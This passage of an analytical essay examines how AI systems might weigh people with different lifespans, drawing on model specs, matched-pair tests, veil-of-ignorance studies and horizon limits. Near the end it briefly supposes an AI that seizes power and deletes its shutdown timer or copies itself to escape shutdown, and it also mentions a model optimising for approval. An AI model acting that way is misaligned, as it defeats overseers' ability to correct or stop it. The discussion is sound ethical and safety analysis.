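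Askell and colleagues also distinguish principals from other people whose interests Claude should consider. When Claude negotiates for a user, for instance, they want it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. If the granddaughter were the only user of the family's system, it would have to consider her grandmother's interests but not represent them. So whether the grandmother counts as a principal could matter more to her than how the system weighs her age.

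OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of people affected.

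*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In the same passage, OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what a user really wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains the user's. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI now lets users override its rule on controlling side effects. This could weaken protection of third parties, although separate rules against harm still apply.

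Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a formula for weighing the interests of future people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about "humanity as a whole" and hope that humanity will avoid mistakes it can't recover from. OpenAI doesn't want a model to decide "what future society should choose". This restraint protects later generations' freedom to decide for themselves, but a manager dividing money between a living woman and her unborn great-grandchildren would still need a way to compare their interests.

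The guidance on long-term interests also leaves the question of lifespan open. A model could consider each woman's long-term flourishing and then add up the years, toss a coin, or give priority to whoever has had less life. In its document, Anthropic asks Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive clues. That sentence is about users who might be children, but it may be the most relevant advice. A system that applied the same caution here would not guess that someone is old and will soon die.

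### Written principles

There are at least five ways to train or constrain how a system weighs lifespans. Researchers have tested some of them for other purposes, but no one seems to have published a test in which any of them taught a model to weigh beneficiaries with different lifespans.

| Method | Tests for other purposes | Status for lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Commercial models | Only proposed |
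| Matched pairs | Gender, race and age | Only proposed |
| Choices behind a veil of ignorance | People choosing rules for AI and for hospitals | Tested on people's choices about age, not in training |
| Weights that update | A numerical example | Only proposed |
| Limits on horizon or lifespan | Horizon limits are common, built-in ageing is not | Only proposed |

A developer could add a principle such as "Give equal interests equal weight however long each person will live, and estimate separately how long each benefit will last." Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic uses such principles. During training, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Training on the revised answers makes similar answers more likely.

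When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of its document, GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The newer models differ from GPT-4o in many ways, so it is unclear how much the written principles contributed to the improvement. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new training methods.

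Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs. A common weakness may be the choice of examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A principle about lifespan would need examples in which the long-lived person should get no advantage, and similar examples in which a longer life does change what is at stake.

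### One matched pair in full

Matched pairs are examples that differ in only one respect. Suppose Maya and Rose are both 20 and in the same severe pain after the same minor operation. The pain will end for both in an hour. The clinic has one dose of a painkiller, which lasts an hour and won't affect how long either of them lives. Doctors expect Maya to live another 60 years and Rose another ten, because Rose has an unrelated illness. The system can give the dose to Maya, give it to Rose or choose at random.

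In the second version, Maya has the illness and will live another 10 years, while Rose will live another 60. Everything else stays the same. The patients are the same age, so they differ only in how many years they have left.

The table shows what the four ethical views imply for the painkiller and for a second pair about a hearing implant. Both patients are deaf, there is only one implant, and nobody else can use it after its owner dies.

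| View | One-hour painkiller | Lifelong implant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the years | No preference | The patient with 60 years |
| Equal weight at the moment of choice | Choose at random | Choose at random |
| Priority to short lives | The patient with ten years, at least to break the tie | The patient with ten years, if each of her years counts more than six times as much |
| Psychological ties to the future | No preference | The patient with 60 years |

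To test a model, researchers would run both versions many times, listing each patient first in half of the runs and counting a random choice as half a dose for each patient. Suppose that in 200 runs of each version, Maya gets the dose 70 per cent of the time when she has 60 years left but 40 per cent of the time when she has ten. Lifespan has then changed her chances by 30 percentage points, whereas luck alone would typically change them by five or fewer. If she got the dose 60 per cent of the time in both versions, the model would be wrongly favouring her for some reason other than lifespan.

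None of the four views implies that the longer-lived patient should get the painkiller more often, so a developer can treat that result as a failure without first deciding which view is right. A consistent preference for the shorter-lived patient would be a failure under equal weight but not under priority to short lives, so the developer should choose a standard before seeing the results. A model should also fail if it chooses at random but its explanation gives more weight to the longer-lived patient's pain, since it might act on that reasoning elsewhere.

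Developers could train on the same pairs. If p₁ is the model's probability of giving Maya the dose in the first version and p₂ is the probability in the second, training could add a penalty of

(p₁ − p₂)².

With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.09, and it falls to zero when lifespan no longer affects the choice. The model could also bring the penalty to zero by always choosing Maya, so the training set would have to vary the names and their order.

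Similar methods have worked for other characteristics. Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Claude 2.0 descriptions of 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's age, race and gender. The model was less favourable to older people. Reminding it that discrimination is illegal substantially reduced such differences. In earlier work on gender bias, other researchers retrained language systems on copies of text with "he" and "she" swapped. These results make matched pairs a promising method for lifespan, but how long someone will live is sometimes relevant to a fund manager's decision, whereas gender is usually irrelevant to a loan.

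### Why the system should not always ignore lifespan

A model that learned to disregard lifespan in every decision would pass the painkiller test but choose who gets the implant by coin toss. That would produce an average of 35 years of hearing, compared with 60 if the longer-lived patient got the implant. Someone who believes in strictly equal weight at the moment of choice might accept that loss. People who hold any of the other three views wouldn't, because those views all treat a 60-year benefit differently from a ten-year one.

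Ignoring lifespan can also hurt short-lived people. Suppose the system offers Maya and Rose identical pensions that start in 15 years. If it ignores how long they will live, it will count this as equal treatment, although Rose will probably die before the first payment. It also couldn't give a dying person an earlier turn.

The better target is for lifespan to affect the system's answer only by changing what is at stake. Under equal weighting of interests, for example, the system should estimate how many years of hearing each patient would gain, but it shouldn't then give Maya's years extra weight because she will live longer. Training therefore needs pairs of cases where the stakes are the same and pairs where they differ. It should penalize the system for changing its answer in the painkiller pair and reward whatever change the developer's chosen view requires in the implant pair.

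Without the second kind, a model might learn a cruder lesson than its developer intended. Askell and colleagues warn that training on narrow behaviour can have broad effects. For example, they say, a rule always to recommend professional help could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model rewarded only for ignoring a patient's prognosis might similarly learn to disregard medical facts it needs. Developers could check for this by keeping some kinds of decision, such as housing or legal disputes, out of training and using them only for tests.

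### Choosing without knowing whose life one will have

Someone still has to decide what the implant pair should reward. Rawls proposed that people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), with five studies and about 2,500 participants. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group, some of whose members started in a better position, should maximise the group's total or prioritise the worst-off.

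People who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to stand by that choice once they knew their position and had a selfish reason to change their minds. That stability would help in a mandate that must last decades, though the studies concerned unequal positions in a game rather than unequal lifespans.

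An earlier experiment, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (Huang and colleagues, 2021), was closer to the question of lifespan. It asked people whether a ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Participants were more inclined to save the younger patient when they considered which policy they would want without knowing whether they were young or old. Older participants otherwise opposed favouring the young, but supported it when they reasoned this way.

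So the veil doesn't necessarily protect people who have little time left. Like the Moral Machine's results, the ventilator result fits both adding up the years and giving priority to short lives. The case of Maya and Rose could separate the two explanations. People behind the veil have an even chance of being either patient. If the longer-lived patient gets the implant and hears for 60 years, each person behind the veil can expect 30 years of hearing, so people who choose this policy are probably adding up the years. Giving the implant to the shorter-lived patient lowers the expected benefit to five years, so choosing that policy would suggest that they put the worst-off first.

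A developer could train a system on such choices, but would have to decide who is behind the veil. If there are one grandmother and 999 copies of a digital mind, and the chooser is equally likely to be any of them, the chooser has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the grandmother.

### Weights that change over time

Principles and examples can shape how a model treats people in a single decision. A model that serves the same people for decades also needs a rule for changing or preserving their influence. Pitis's rule for updating weights, including the version that gradually forgets past principals, is one candidate. Pitis demonstrates it only with the calculation about work and play, so the paper doesn't show whether a trained language model would follow it reliably.

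The rule assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest value, but language models choose among possible outputs with different probabilities. Pitis extends the rule to such models by treating the logarithm of an option's relative probability as its value. For example, if option A has a combined value of 2 and option B a value of 1, the model might choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Changing a principal's weight would then shift the odds gradually. Pitis describes this extension as practical rather than ethically justified.

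Matched pairs could test whether a system applies the rule to people's patience rather than their remaining lifespan. Each pair would have two equally patient principals, one with 60 years left to live and one with ten, and the system would update their weights after five years. The weights should remain equal. If the shorter-lived person's weight has fallen, the system has treated a risk of death as impatience.

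Pitis also raises the possibility that an "objective" time preference applies to everyone, which would remove the conflict that makes changing weights necessary. A designer who believes that δ should be zero could propose zero as that preference, at least for decisions between people.

### Limiting the agent's horizon or life

A designer could also stop counting outcomes after a fixed number of years. With a ten-year horizon, the granddaughter's training course would be worth 5 units instead of 31, and the grandmother's care, worth 12, would come first. This helps the grandmother only by ignoring everything that happens to her granddaughter after age 30. It also wouldn't prevent a series of one-year delays. A fixed payment date would prevent them and still let the system count the granddaughter's whole life.

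Limiting the agent's own lifespan is a more radical proposal. Some philosophers have asked whether designers should make an artificial general intelligence age and die, for instance by coding in an irreversible shutdown that triggers on a set date or after a set number of tasks. They have in mind a conscious being with the same moral standing as a human, and nobody has shown that current models fit that description.

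The strongest reason for making such a system mortal is safety. Human dictators eventually die, but an ageless system that seized power could keep it forever. Mortality would also limit the duty to supply the system with electricity and repairs, and would slow the growth of a population competing for energy and minerals. But a system capable of seizing power might also be able to delete its shutdown timer or copy itself before the timer ran out, so the timer would be only a backup for other safeguards.

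Other arguments appeal to the being's own good. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl thought that immortal people could postpone every action, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would become unbearably dull. A common reply is that designers need not give an AI a tendency to procrastinate or a capacity for boredom. This is plausible for boredom, but it does not settle the worry about procrastination, because Hutter's immortal agent waited forever without any human weakness of will.

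One argument against mortality is that cutting short the life of a being with full moral standing is a grave harm, perhaps worse than shortening a human life, because the being would not otherwise have had to die of old age. Giving only some of these beings an end date would also treat equals unequally. And if the main purpose is to save humans money or reduce their risks, the designers are using the being as a means. These objections are strong for a conscious being, although a serious enough danger to everyone else might outweigh them. They don't apply to an end date for fund-management software that has no interests of its own.

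Giving the software an end date would do little for the family fund, though, because a successor could continue the same delays. An end date could even make the weighting worse if the system's rewards stopped at shutdown. A system with five years to run would value the granddaughter's course at 2.5 units, so its designer would have to reward it for outcomes that occur after it shuts down.

Shutting down an agent can also harm the people who rely on it. Gabriel and colleagues describe how a 2023 update to Replika, a companion chatbot, reportedly devastated many users because their companions seemed less human. They want developers to be open about how long their systems will last and to let users take their data elsewhere. If the grandmother's assistant will shut down when she is 85, she should know that before she comes to depend on it, and its record of what the fund owes her should pass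 to its successor.
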